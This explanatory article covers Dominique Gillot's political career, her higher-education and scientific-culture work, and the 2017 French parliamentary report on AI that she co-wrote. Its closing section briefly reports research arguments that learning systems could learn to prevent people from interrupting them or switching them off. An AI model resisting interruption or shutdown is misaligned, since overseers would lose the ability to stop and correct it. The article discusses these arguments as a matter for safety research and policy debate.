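# Dominique Gillot: career, disability policy and the 2017 French parliamentary report on artificial intelligence

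## Who is Dominique Gillot, and what offices has she held?

Dominique Gillot, born on 11 July 1949, is a French Socialist politician and former schoolteacher. She sat in the National Assembly from 1997 to 1999 and served as a junior minister under Prime Minister Lionel Jospin from 1999 to 2001. She was mayor of Éragny-sur-Oise, a town north-west of Paris, from 2001 to 2014, and represented the department of Val-d'Oise in the Senate from 2011 to 2017. People who work on AI policy mostly know her for the French Parliament's first full technology-assessment report on artificial intelligence, which she and the deputy Claude de Ganay published in March 2017, during her last months as a senator. By then she had spent forty years in local and national politics, much of it on social policy.

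Gillot has been a deputy, a senator, a secretary of state and a rapporteur. A deputy is one of the 577 members of the National Assembly, the lower house, whom voters elect directly in two rounds for five years. A senator sits in the upper house for six years and is elected by an electoral college, most of whose members represent town and village councils. A secretary of state is a junior minister, usually under a full minister. A rapporteur is a member of Parliament who studies a bill or subject for a committee or office and writes its report. Gillot and de Ganay wrote the 2017 AI report as rapporteurs for OPECST, the Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment, a body of deputies and senators that reports to both chambers on science and technology.

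### From the classroom to the Assembly

Gillot was a local politician for twenty years before she held any national office. According to Le Quotidien du médecin, a newspaper for doctors, she joined the Socialist Party in 1974, Éragny's municipal council in 1977 and the departmental council in 1979, and taught primary school until 1997.

Gillot won her seat in the National Assembly in the election that made Jospin prime minister. Standing in Val-d'Oise's 2nd constituency, she took 21 per cent in the first round, behind Régis Humbert of the centre-right UDF on nearly 27, then narrowly beat him in the run-off by about 2,300 votes. One of her written questions as a deputy, *Question écrite n° 1291*, was addressed to the secretary of state for health, a post she would soon hold, and concerned the finances of the hospitals in her department. She attributed their troubles to the hospital reform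 of the previous prime minister, Alain Juppé, and asked about the effect on the staff's working conditions and careers.

Jospin commissioned a report from her on the place of deaf people in French society, which she delivered in 1998. She was rapporteur for the family section of the social security financing law in 1998 and 1999. From December 1998 she led the Observatoire de la parité, the state body monitoring equality between women and men. When she left to join the government, the Observatoire's *Nomination de Mme Dominique Gillot au Secrétariat d'Etat à la Santé* (1999) recorded that she had given Jospin proposals for achieving political parity, and that her ministerial staff had as many women as men.

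### Three titles in twenty months

Accounts of her ministerial career disagree, partly because her title changed twice. She became secretary of state for health and social action on 28 July 1999, and Jean-Pierre Pernot took over her seat in the Assembly. The reshuffle of March 2000 added disabled people to her responsibilities. *Les nouveaux défis qui attendent le French Doctor*, in Le Quotidien du médecin, reported in February 2001 that she had lost responsibility for health, kept it for disabled people and gained it for elderly people. The French national library's record, *France. Secrétariat d'Etat aux personnes âgées et aux personnes handicapées (2001-2001)*, dates this last and shortest-lived office from 7 February to 27 March. Biographies that say she left the government on 7 February are therefore seven weeks too early.

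Gillot never held a full ministry, though accounts of her career tend to overstate her rank. Even *Dix médecins sortants conservent leur siège*, a 2011 article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin, counted her as one of two former "health ministers" entering the Senate. She served under the minister for employment and solidarity, first Martine Aubry and then, from autumn 2000, Élisabeth Guigou.

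### Her record at health

Gillot's predecessor was Bernard Kouchner, a founder of Médecins sans frontières and the most popular politician in France. She knew little about health policy and had a reputation for hard work. A few weeks into the job, she told Le Quotidien du médecin that she wanted to rebuild trust with doctors, reform patients' rights, and do more against smoking and alcohol abuse.

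Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), then became the dominant issue. It destroys the brains of cattle, and people who eat infected meat can develop a fatal variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Several ministers shared responsibility for the government's response. Gillot followed the introduction of screening tests and the research on the human disease. The agriculture minister, Jean Glavany, did most of the public speaking, and Gillot at times had trouble making herself heard.

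On 7 November 2000, Gillot said that France might see dozens more cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The remark infuriated Jospin, who was then at the height of a public quarrel with President Jacques Chirac over BSE. Le Parisien announced that she would soon lose her job. She complained of a plot and barely kept her post, according to *Les rumeurs sur le retour de Bernard Kouchner au gouvernement s'intensifient*, in Le Quotidien du médecin. The article suggested that Jospin did not want to look panicked or to reshuffle the government again so soon after replacing Aubry with Guigou. It called her statement ill-judged but did not dispute the number. By the end of January, Le Monde drily listed her among the ministers who were setting an example by eating beef.

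She had more to show on issues other than BSE. In February 2000 she launched a five-year plan against cancer, which cancer specialists backed. One, Professor Jean Clavier, said they now had everything they needed to declare war on the disease. She insisted that her own administration was responsible for raising the alarm in food-poisoning outbreaks, such as listeriosis epidemics. During France's presidency of the European Union in the second half of 2000, she pushed for a European system of health surveillance. She also defended gynaecology as a medical specialty and continued Kouchner's programmes on pain, palliative care and suicide prevention. Her last major act in the health post was a five-year plan to improve the nation's diet. The coverage is too early to show what the cancer and diet plans achieved.

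Gillot's job as health secretary covered many unrelated subjects. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral des séances du mardi 23 janvier 2001* (2001) lists questions from nine deputies that she was due to answer that morning, two weeks before she lost the health portfolio. They covered medical waste, defibrillators, insurance for the seriously ill, industrial hazards and the social contributions of newspaper deliverers. At the same sitting, the industry secretary, Christian Pierret, told deputies that Gillot had appointed a panel of experts on mobile phones and health, led by the Grenoble physician Denis Zmirou, and that its report would be public. Appointing this panel was the closest her ministerial work came to the technology assessment she later did at OPECST.

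Gillot's clearest failure was the patients' rights bill, which she named as a priority in 1999 but had not brought to Parliament by the time she left the health post. The bill, part of a wider law to modernise the health system, was to give patients direct access to their medical files and compensation for medical accidents where no one was at fault. At a conference of AIDES, the French AIDS association, she denied any "political ill will" and blamed the parliamentary timetable.

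The crowded parliamentary calendar only partly explains the delay to the patients' rights bill. Looking back in 2002, Le Quotidien du médecin's *Santé protection sociale les cinq ans du gouvernement Jospin* found that the government had finished most of its health business and that the calendar had left only a bioethics bill unpassed. But in February 2001 the patients' rights bill had still not gone to the council of ministers, the weekly cabinet meeting that has to approve a government bill before Parliament receives it. The delay was therefore still within the government, even if the government was waiting for a free slot in Parliament. Kouchner took the bill over, and Parliament passed it as the law of 4 March 2002, known in France as the Kouchner law.

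### Losing health, then leaving

Rumours that Kouchner would return circulated for weeks before he did. When Gillot rose in the Assembly to answer a question about Alzheimer's disease, the deputy Jean-Pierre Soisson shouted "Wait for Mr Kouchner!", according to the Assemblée nationale's record. The Socialist Party's spokesman, Vincent Peillon, said that she had not done badly and that the question of replacing her did not arise. *Rumeurs sur le retour imminent de Bernard Kouchner*, in Le Quotidien du médecin, reported his defence and included a prediction that she would stay in government with only the disability portfolio, which proved nearly right.

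Gillot's post was weak. A secretary of state for health could advise, but the minister above made the decisions and held the health insurance budget. Kouchner had argued since 1993 that no health minister could run an effective policy without control of that budget, and he bargained hard for it before his return. He did not get it, but he was given the rank of delegated minister, which came with a seat in cabinet. However, he had held the same junior post as Gillot from 1997 to 1999 without damage to his standing, so the weakness of the post cannot fully explain her difficulties. Le Quotidien du médecin reported the view that she had not been convincing, and expected Guigou to find Kouchner a more stimulating partner, though a less easy one.

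Gillot did not dwell on criticism. "You have to explain, repeat and go over it again: that's politics," she told Le Quotidien du médecin shortly before the change. This is a schoolteacher's view of the job, and it fits a little awkwardly with November 2000, when explaining had got her into trouble.

Gillot had little time in her new post. The main reform for elderly people was already under way. According to *Sommet santé Elisabeth Guigou appelle au dialogue*, in Le Quotidien du médecin, Guigou had announced a more generous allowance to help the 1.2 million people who needed daily care stay at home, and she hoped to have it in force by January 2002. Gillot won Éragny in the municipal elections of 11 and 18 March 2001 and had left the government by 27 March.

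The likely reason is Jospin's rule that nobody should be a minister and a mayor at once. He had set it out in 1997 but allowed exceptions. Four were still in place that spring, as the opposition deputy Georges Tron complained in the Assembly. Jospin replied to Tron's *Question au Gouvernement n° 2657* that thirteen of his ministers had won in March and that the rule would apply, perhaps more widely than before. A later written reply to Deprez's *Question écrite n° 60440* (2001) stated that ministers who had become mayors had chosen between the two jobs. Neither reply names Gillot.

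The rule prevented Gillot from keeping both posts, but it is less certain that she freely chose which one to give up. Le Monde reported on 21 March that all the ministers in this position had already decided to stay in government, except Louis Besson, the mayor of Chambéry, and possibly Jean-Jack Queyranne in Lyon. By that account, Gillot should have given up the town hall. Either the newspaper overlooked her, she changed her mind, or Jospin overruled her.

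Her portfolio was then split between a ministry that covered disabled people, family and childhood, and a new secretary of state for elderly people, Paulette Guinchard-Kunstler. Ten months later Aschieri, a deputy from the governing majority, named Gillot in *Question écrite n° 71809* (2002) as one of four women whose places in government had gone to men. A man, Kouchner, had succeeded her in health, but responsibility for elderly people had gone to a woman, Guinchard-Kunstler.

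### Mayor of Éragny

Gillot was a minister before she became a mayor, the reverse of the usual French order. In 2002 she stood for her old Assembly seat but lost the run-off to Axel Poniatowski of the centre-right UMP, taking 46.9 per cent of the vote.

Éragny is one of the communes of Cergy-Pontoise, a new town that the state planned in the 1960s. It had grown from a large village of 3,500 people to a suburb of 17,000, and its main problem was the RN 184, a road that cuts the town in half. The road served as a substitute for a missing section of the Francilienne, the outer ring motorway around Paris. Gillot's *Discours D. Gillot* (2006) put its traffic at 60,000 vehicles a day.

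Gillot gave her fullest account of the fight over the road in a speech to a public meeting on 5 April 2006, *Discours de Dominique Gillot* (2006). She was arguing for her town as its mayor, so she mostly blamed the state. Nine neighbourhoods lined the road, with some 7,000 residents and 1,000 schoolchildren. Pedestrians could not cross in one go at any of its five junctions. Lorries used the side streets to avoid the queues and broke up the pavements. From 2001 the town asked the state and the department for help, and they always answered that the future A104 motorway would solve the problem, though nobody could give a timetable or a budget for it.

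On Christmas Day 2003 a driver killed a resident who was crossing the RN 184. Gillot pressed the prefect, the state's representative in the department, and obtained a working committee of state road engineers and local authorities. She wanted the road turned into an urban boulevard with safe crossings. The engineers objected that crossings would slow traffic, which was supposed to flow on a national road. According to Gillot, studies commissioned by the committee confirmed the town's complaints, and the engineers dropped their objection. Feasibility work on two roundabouts was due in 2005, but in September 2004 the state decided to hold a public debate on the motorway, and all improvements to the RN 184 stopped.

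The planned motorway had already harmed Éragny, though it had not been built. The state had reserved a corridor for it across the south of the town about forty years earlier. Owners there could not sell, extend or rebuild, and squatters and polluting businesses had moved in. Gillot argued that the town deserved compensation whatever the outcome.

Her residents beside the RN 184 had every reason to want a motorway soon, while those beside the corridor wanted it somewhere else. That evening she set conditions for both outcomes without choosing a route. If the motorway came through Éragny, it had to run in a bored tunnel, because digging a trench and covering it over would be too destructive. If it went elsewhere, the state had to release the land. She also warned that, with national elections coming, the decision would probably be delayed again.

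Voters in Éragny re-elected her in 2008. She lost to Thibault Humbert of the UMP in the March 2014 local elections, which went badly for Socialists across the country.

### Senator

Gillot was elected to the Senate on 25 September 2011 (Sénat, 2011) and was both senator and mayor until 2014. She could hold both offices because Jospin's rule applied only to ministers, and the law that stops members of Parliament from running a town hall did not take effect until 2017.

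Gillot came to artificial intelligence through her work in the Senate. She worked on the 2013 higher-education law, chaired the CNCSTI, the national council for scientific, technical and industrial culture, and sat on OPECST. She also chaired the CNCPH, the council of disabled people that the government consults on disability policy. The 2017 AI report came out six months before her term ended, and she did not stand again.

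## What did she do for universities, research and scientific culture?

Gillot's main work in the Senate was on universities. She was its rapporteur for the higher education and research law of 22 July 2013, known in France as the Fioraso law after the minister, Geneviève Fioraso. Her name is on the title page of the committee report, *Projet de loi relatif à l’enseignement supérieur et à la recherche* (2013), and the Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral, Séance du mercredi 19 juin 2013* (2013) lists her as the culture committee's rapporteur.

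She already knew the subject. Less than two months after her election, she and the senator Jean-Pierre Plancade signed the committee's opinion on the 2012 budget for research and higher education, *Recherche et enseignement supérieur* (2011). They signed the opinion on the 2013 budget a year later. In spring 2013 she also co-wrote two reports that supplied much of her case for the new law.

In March 2013, Gillot and Ambroise Dupont, a UMP senator, reported on how the 2007 law on university autonomy was working in *Mise en œuvre de la loi n° 2007-1199 du 10 août 2007*. The law had given universities control of their budgets and staff, but Gillot and Dupont found that the alliances between universities had little strategic purpose. Dupont was criticising the results of a reform from his own party's time in government, so the finding was more than a Socialist complaint.

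In April she and the senator Philippe Adnot reported on university funding. They found that universities badly lacked proper cost accounting, and that small universities tended to be furthest from the staffing levels that the state's funding formula gave them. Gillot later used this as an argument for grouping universities together, because a large university is roughly several small ones combined, and their surpluses and shortages partly cancel out. Merging evens out the averages, but it does not by itself add a post to a department that is short of staff.

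### The 2013 law

Fioraso's bill was the first under the Fifth Republic to deal with both higher education and research. Gillot supported it but objected to treating universities mainly as a way to make the economy more competitive. The government had made the "transfer" of research results to the economy a new mission for universities, which worried several senators. Gillot proposed making transfer one of several ways research serves society, alongside innovation, expert advice and support for public policy, and the committee agreed.

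The UMP moved that the Senate reject the bill without debating its articles. Michel Savin, who defended the motion, told Fioraso that his group did not doubt her wish to improve the system, according to the Sénat. The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral, Séance du jeudi 20 juin 2013* (2013) records that Gillot and Fioraso both spoke after him. The motion failed. The senators were still debating the bill the next day, and the Sénat's *Séance du vendredi 21 juin 2013* (2013) lists Gillot among the closing speakers. Much of the resistance to particular articles came from deputies and the universities themselves.

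### Courses in foreign languages

The deputies argued longest about the use of English. Under the Toubon law of 1994, universities had to teach, examine and supervise theses in French, except in language courses and where the teacher was a visiting foreigner. Fioraso wanted further exceptions for courses under a European programme or an agreement with a foreign institution. She aimed to raise the share of foreign students from 12 per cent (280,000 people) to 15 per cent.

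The National Assembly spent almost an entire sitting on this article. Deputies who wanted to protect French secured several conditions. Universities could teach these courses only partly in a foreign language, foreign students had to learn French, and their command of it had to count towards the degree.

Gillot backed the exceptions and observed that universities were already getting round the Toubon law. About 795 programmes included teaching in English, and 165 of them were taught only in English. She also faulted the deputies' wording for requiring a course to meet three conditions at once. Because one condition was that the course be part of a multilingual cross-border degree, the wording would have favoured France's immediate neighbours over other European countries.

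Her committee made classes in French culture compulsory for all foreign students on these courses and limited French lessons to those who did not speak the language. It also dropped the rule that a course could be only partly in a foreign language, reasoning that the culture classes would be in French anyway. Under the committee's text, a degree could therefore have been taught entirely in English apart from some classes on French history.

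The deputies had asked the government to report on the effects within two years. Gillot's committee changed this to three years, because the first would be a transition, and extended the report to cover courses that foreign institutions teach in French. Deputies and senators kept both changes in the text they negotiated at the end, as the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 9 juillet 2013* (2013) shows.

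Gillot also wanted to simplify the residence rules for foreign students. On her initiative the committee added measures from a bill that she had tabled in February:

- Graduates would have twelve months instead of six to look for a first job in France.
- After a year of study, students would receive a permit for several years, up to four for a doctorate, instead of having to renew it at the prefecture.
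- Anyone with a French doctorate could stay without limit.

She said the existing formalities were often humiliating, and argued that free movement would let graduates work with both countries without depriving poorer countries of talent.

### University groupings

Since 2006 most French universities had joined regional alliances known as PRES. Gillot called some of them empty shells. Their members shared equipment and services but made their own decisions on teaching and research, and universities that had only just gained control of their budgets were reluctant to give up powers.

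Fioraso's bill required the public universities and colleges of an area to coordinate by merging, forming a "community of universities and institutions" with its own board, or associating with a lead university. In each case, the state would sign a single contract for the whole area.

Smaller universities feared that a large neighbour would take over. In March 2013 the University of Haute-Alsace, in Mulhouse, protested against a draft contract that put the University of Strasbourg in charge of higher education and research policy in Alsace. Haute-Alsace expected to lose its research and become an undergraduate college. After negotiations, both universities' boards approved a contract in May.

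Gillot took the fear seriously, and wrote that a site contract must not become a straitjacket. Her committee responded mainly by making the communities more democratic. Staff and students would directly elect at least half of a community's board. The government had proposed at least 40 per cent and left the voting method open. Every list of candidates had to include people from at least three-quarters of the member institutions. The committee also strengthened the council on which each institution had a seat, by having it prepare the main decisions on strategy and budget.

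These rules gave more power to lecturers and students than to the universities as institutions. The government had reserved at least 20 per cent of the board for representatives of the member institutions, and the committee lowered this minimum to 10 per cent. A small university could therefore still be outvoted, though its staff would have a better chance of a seat.

### The new evaluation body

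Many researchers disliked AERES, the agency that had assessed universities and laboratories since the 2006 research law. Fioraso proposed to replace it with a High Council, the HCERES. Laboratories could then choose another evaluator, and the High Council would only check that evaluator's methods.

Gillot accepted the change but defended the record of the old agency, AERES, which had assessed every research unit in the country at least once by the same procedure. It had also already answered some of its critics by dropping the overall marks it gave to laboratories. She warned that a unit belonging to several institutions would go unevaluated if those institutions could not agree on an evaluator. Nearly half of France's 3,000 or more research units belong to more than one institution, and a few belong to seven or eight. She added that very few institutions wanted to use another evaluator,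 so it is unclear how much the reform would lighten evaluation.

Her committee approved the High Council and added rules on transparency, conflicts of interest and the right of those being evaluated to respond. It also made two changes that fit her wider interests. Evaluators of publicly funded research would have to consider whether scientists had involved citizens in producing knowledge, and OPECST would examine whether state support for private research, including the research tax credit, was effective.

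### Places for technical and vocational school-leavers

French pupils take a general, technological or vocational baccalauréat, and all three give access to university. Most students with a technological or vocational baccalauréat fail there. Of the students who began a degree in 2007, more than a third of those with a general baccalauréat finished in three years, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those with a technological one and fewer than 3 per cent of those with a vocational one.

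They do better on two-year courses with closer supervision, in university institutes of technology (IUT) or the advanced technician sections of lycées (STS). But admission to these courses is selective and often favours students from the general stream. Students with the scientific baccalauréat alone took more than 40 per cent of first-year IUT places.

The government wanted to let rectors, the heads of the regional education authorities, reserve a minimum share of IUT places for technological pupils and of STS places for vocational ones, but Gillot's committee made this compulsory. Gillot argued that persuasion had achieved almost nothing, as the proportion of technological pupils going on to an IUT had risen only from 9.1 to 9.6 per cent in a decade.

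Quotas may admit students who then fail, and Gillot's own figures give this objection some support. In 2011, 54.5 per cent of candidates with a vocational baccalauréat passed the technicians' diploma, far more than the 3 per cent mentioned earlier but well below the 82.6 per cent of those from the general stream. She replied that the quotas had to come with extra teaching, and the committee added a provision to the bill allowing universities to offer adapted courses and tutoring.

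Gillot also amended a new right for the best pupils of every lycée to enter selective courses. She extended it to the best pupils in each stream, so that those in the scientific stream would not take all the places. She removed the rectors' power to add their own tests, so that baccalauréat results would be enough.

Another disagreement concerned the preparatory classes for France's elite colleges, which are free and mostly attract children from well-off families. The deputies had voted to end free tuition in these classes. Gillot expected the Constitutional Council to strike this down, since the constitution protects free public education. She proposed instead that the students also enrol at a partner university, where they would pay the ordinary fees and could use the library and other services. She openly presented this as a way round the constitutional objection.

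She also made disabled students and staff a priority. On her initiative, the committee adopted the principle of the "inclusive university" and required each university to draw up a multi-year disability plan. Each university's president would have to report to its board on progress.

### The council for scientific culture

In France, "scientific, technical and industrial culture" covers everything that brings science to the public, from museums and science festivals to school clubs and factory heritage. The government created the CNCSTI, a national council for this field, in 2012. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government denied that the council duplicated an existing body. According to the Ministère de la Culture's *Conseil national de la Culture scientifique, technique et industrielle (CNCSTI)*, the council's members come from ministries, research bodies,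 museums, science centres and local government, among others, and its chair is always a member of Parliament.

The 2013 law gave the council its main task. It transferred the coordination of scientific culture to the regions but left the state responsible for a national strategy. Since 2011, the state had left that coordination to Universcience, the public body that runs the Palais de la Découverte. Gillot had helped to write the principles behind the strategy. Her committee had added citizen participation in research to the missions of universities and replaced the "dissemination" of scientific culture with its "sharing" in the aims of research policy. A decree of July 2014 changed the council's membership, and she became its chair on 2 April 2015.

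On 9 March 2017 she presented the strategy to the culture minister, Audrey Azoulay, and the secretary of state for higher education and research, Thierry Mandon, as the Ministère de la Culture's *Remise de la Strategie nationale de la culture scientifique technique et industrielle* reported. The ceremony took place at the Palais de la Découverte, a science museum in Paris. The strategy was the first of its kind in France and was to run for five years. The CNCSTI's *Stratégie nationale de culture scientifique technique et industrielle* was for the whole population, but gave priority to people with the least contact with science, people aged 3 to 20, and girls, whom the council wanted to encourage into scientific careers.

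The council chose four themes: equality between women and men, climate change, Europe and the history of science. It also set five lines of work:

- better recognition for people who work in scientific culture
- understanding of digital technology and its effects
- the use of science in democratic debate and public policy
- wider sharing of the scientific method
- technical and industrial culture

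Funding was the weak point. The state was spending about €250 million a year on scientific culture, mostly in grants to its own institutions. To increase this, the CNCSTI asked for 1 to 2 per cent of the additional budget that the government's White Paper had set out for higher education and research. But ministers received the request only weeks before a presidential election. *Faire de la culture scientifique, technique et industrielle une priorité* (2017), an interview in the museum journal La Lettre de l'OCIM, mentions approaches to the campaign teams about tying this funding to the research budget.

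The strategy was also voluntary, and each museum, university or region would apply it as its aims and resources allowed. The council had yet to choose indicators for judging the strategy's success, and a first review was due at the end of 2018. The council first met in its new form in September 2018, eighteen months after the handover, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Ouverture de la réunion du Conseil national de la culture scientifique* (2018). Gillot had left the Senate by then and could no longer chair the council.

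### What she wanted citizens to understand

In her speech that day, Gillot traced the idea of scientific culture to a belief from the French Revolution that people need knowledge to be free and equal citizens. She said that information had become easy to find and that the harder task was to help people judge it and connect it with their own lives.

She wanted the public to understand how scientists work as well as what they have found. She told the audience that scientific method involves doubt, but that this does not make all opinions equal. Global warming was not a Chinese plot, she said, and there was no such thing as "alternative facts", a phrase that one of President Trump's advisers had made famous that January. She complained that science was getting too little attention in the French presidential campaign, and regretted that beliefs were being presented as truths to stir up supporters.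 In her preface to the strategy, she wrote that democracy is an illusion without informed choice by citizens.

Gillot also asked politicians to base laws on scientific work rather than on excitement or the influence of organised groups, and cited OPECST's reports as an example. She admitted that many researchers, especially in the social sciences, feared that politicians would strip their findings of nuance and use them for party ends. She called herself an optimist and thought younger scientists were more willing to take that risk.

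She was a little too confident that science could bring political debate back to "the real issues". Research can show that the climate is warming, but people who accept this may still disagree about who should pay to stop it. She was more convincing when she said that science had to earn public trust through daily discussion, and that experts should work with the public rather than simply inform it.

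She also mentioned the "demystification" of artificial intelligence among her commitments. Five days later, on 14 March, OPECST adopted the report on AI that she and de Ganay had written.

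## What did her 2017 report say about AI and its dangers, and how does it stand now?

In the 2017 AI report, Gillot and de Ganay argued that AI would do much more good than harm, and that its real dangers lay in biased data, opaque algorithms, changes in employment and the power of a few large companies. They called it a fantasy that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would arrive soon. Many of their practical proposals resemble measures that France and the EU later adopted. Their dismissal of people who feared losing control of AI looks much weaker in 2026 than it did then.

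### Six months of interviews

The Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST to study AI on 29 February 2016. Two weeks later AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, completed a match victory that many people had thought impossible, beating the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. OPECST appointed the two rapporteurs in May. Gillot had become interested in AI at a conference of university presidents in 2015, and she treated the study as part of the same effort as her strategy for scientific culture.

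De Ganay and Gillot (2017), in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, wrote that they had little more than six months for their inquiries because of the coming elections, and they called the result exploratory. They concentrated on research and ethics, treated economics as secondary and set aside military and medical uses. The report's second volume lists their trips to Geneva, Britain, the United States and Brussels, and to a seminar on AI ethics in Arcachon. On 19 January 2017 they held a day of public hearings at the Senate. Gillot chaired three of the five round tables, on research strategy, social and economic questions, and law.

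They also met people who took the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, including Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. They interviewed the president of a French association that wanted a worldwide ban on AI research, and found his case well constructed but excessive. They did not know this field well. For example, they wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was a Berkeley University body founded in 2016 and led by Russell. The institute is an independent organisation founded in 2000, and Russell runs a different centre.

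OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017.

### Fifteen proposals

Each word of the title stands for an aim. AI should be "controlled", meaning as safe, transparent and fair as possible. It should be "useful", so that everyone benefits, after a wide public debate. And it should be "demystified", because the rapporteurs thought that public resistance came largely from unfounded visions of catastrophe. They grouped their proposals under these three words:

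- **Controlled (1 to 5):** no excessive legal constraint on research; safe, transparent and fair algorithms; ethics courses for AI students; a national ethics institute; retraining for workers.
- **Useful (6 to 11):** stronger basic and public research; European champions; investment in socially useful AI; more university courses and at least one international centre; prize competitions; more women and more diversity in research.
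- **Demystified (12 to 15):** computing lessons in schools; information campaigns, a trade fair and television programmes; public education about the practical effects of AI; vigilance about alarmist uses of the concept.

In proposal 1, they advised against strong legal constraints on research and wanted any rules to be European or international. They feared a broad use of the precautionary principle, which allows a state to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. They argued that France had good researchers and would put itself out of the competition by holding them back.

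Proposal 2 is the most concrete. De Ganay and Gillot wanted AI systems and robots to have emergency stops, and logs like an aircraft's flight recorder so that investigators could trace a bad decision. They preferred transparent technologies to opaque ones that performed equally well. An international charter would set out good practice, and citizens would always know whether they were dealing with a machine or a person. They acknowledged that stopping a system abruptly could itself do serious harm, and they were not sure that anyone could meet all these demands. The roboticist Raja Chatila told them that by the time someone needs an emergency stop it is already too late, so operators should watch a system constantly for early signs of trouble.

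The ethics institute in proposal 4 would lead public debate, coordinate research on explaining algorithms and advise the authorities. The rapporteurs wanted private companies to help pay for it, and gave as a model the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook and other American firms had founded in 2016. Depending on these firms for money would have made it hard for the institute to investigate a suspicion that de Ganay raised on 14 March. He wondered whether they and Elon Musk were talking about human extinction to distract people from privacy and the use of their data, though he gave them the benefit of the doubt.

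Proposal 6 responded to the dominance of private research. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat had told the rapporteurs that nearly all graduates of the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure left France as soon as they finished. De Ganay and Gillot wanted funding to last longer than the usual three to five years, along with large national projects and large public datasets, such as French-language data or anonymised health records. They thought only basic research could make algorithms explainable. They did not cost these measures, but quoted an estimate by Bertrand Braunschweig of the computing institute Inria of €100 million a year for ten years, from public and private sources combined.

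Proposal 15 is mild, though it sounds like a call to police opinion. The rapporteurs suggested checks on advertising, a non-binding code for companies that use "AI" as a sales word, and training for journalists, all within the limits of free expression. Polls had prompted their concern. By the government's figures, 65 per cent of French people were worried about AI, against 36 per cent of Britons and 22 per cent of Americans. Another survey found that people who knew more about algorithms trusted them more. The rapporteurs took this as a reason to teach the public about AI, though it does not show that teaching would reassure those who were worried.

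### The dangers they accepted and the one they rejected

De Ganay and Gillot wrote that it would be dishonest to deny that AI carried risks. They explained that bias comes mostly from data. An algorithm that learns from the records of an unequal society will repeat that society's discrimination, often without anyone noticing. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of why deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, worked so well. They worried that personalised news feeds would limit people to opinions they already held, and they expected a few American and Chinese platforms to dominate the economy.

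They reported forecasts that between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs would disappear. They thought such studies underestimated the new jobs AI would create, but admitted that nobody knew the net effect on jobs. They also had high hopes that AI would help elderly and disabled people.

In a short passage on safety, they accepted a version of the fear they are known for rejecting. They described a study by Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf of a military crisis caused by AI systems that neither wished to do harm nor understood what they were doing. Each human choice and mechanism in the chain might be harmless on its own, but the combination could be dangerous. They added that Google had raised the possibility that learning systems could learn to prevent people from interrupting them, and they asked for more research.

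They treated superintelligence separately, together with the singularity, the supposed point after which AI passes human intelligence and improves beyond human control. They noted that AI had gone through repeated cycles of hope and disappointment, and that the intelligent computer Alan Turing had predicted by the end of the twentieth century had not arrived. They also stressed that existing systems were narrow. AlphaGo might be the best Go player ever, but it could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. They cited experts who thought the disaster scenarios far-fetched, including Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research. They expected people and machines to work together, as in chess, where they believed a human with a computer still beat any computer alone.

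They also argued, more philosophically, that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation. They drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer that follows rules can imitate a mind without having one.

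Even if Searle is right, AI could still be dangerous. A system can do great damage without understanding anything, as the rapporteurs assumed in their military example.

They were also inconsistent about dates. They wrote that nobody could scientifically establish when human-level AI would arrive, and mocked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for trying. But they also called the threat of superintelligence in the short term "pure fantasy", though they couldn't rule out an early date if nobody could know the date at all. They quoted Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, who had warned that it might come sooner than expected, but they did not answer him.

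### Was there "no serious argument" behind the 2015 letter?

De Ganay and Gillot traced the public's fears to an open letter of January 2015. They wrote that no serious argument supported the letter's warning about AI turning malicious, but that the letter had still strengthened irrational anxieties. In their English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, they added that the warning had no scientific basis.

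The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much calmer than de Ganay and Gillot made it sound. Its signatories called the potential benefits of AI "huge" and asked for research on how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The rapporteurs quoted much the same passage 160 pages after attacking the letter. Their criticism of the letter on its own was partly fair, since it is only a few paragraphs long and consists mostly of assertions.

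*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), a longer document published with the letter, sets out the arguments and lists examples of useful research. On control, it argues that a system that picks the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including being switched off. This requires only a goal and enough ability to pursue it, not malice. The argument is serious, though people may dispute how likely this is in practice. De Ganay and Gillot credited the same problem to Google a year later and thought it worth researching. Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the Google work, had signed the letter.

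The signatories also included people who worked in the field. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, lists Russell, all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the main American AI association among the first to sign. The 2017 report cites one of those founders, Mustafa Suleyman, for the view that nobody can predict when human-level AI will come. In a later version of the research document, under the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously" contested critics' description of their agenda as "anti-AI".

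### What Gillot said herself

According to the minutes of 14 March 2017, Gillot presented the history of AI, the technical questions, superintelligence and the first five proposals, and her co-rapporteur de Ganay covered the state of research, the economy, ethics and the other ten. Gillot kept close to their joint text but was sometimes blunter. The two had written of "unfounded" visions of catastrophe, but she told her colleagues that these visions were wrong and "spread by ignorant people", which was unfair given who had signed the letter.

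She also insisted that whatever AI knows, a human has taught it. DeepMind presented a counterexample in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and easily beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

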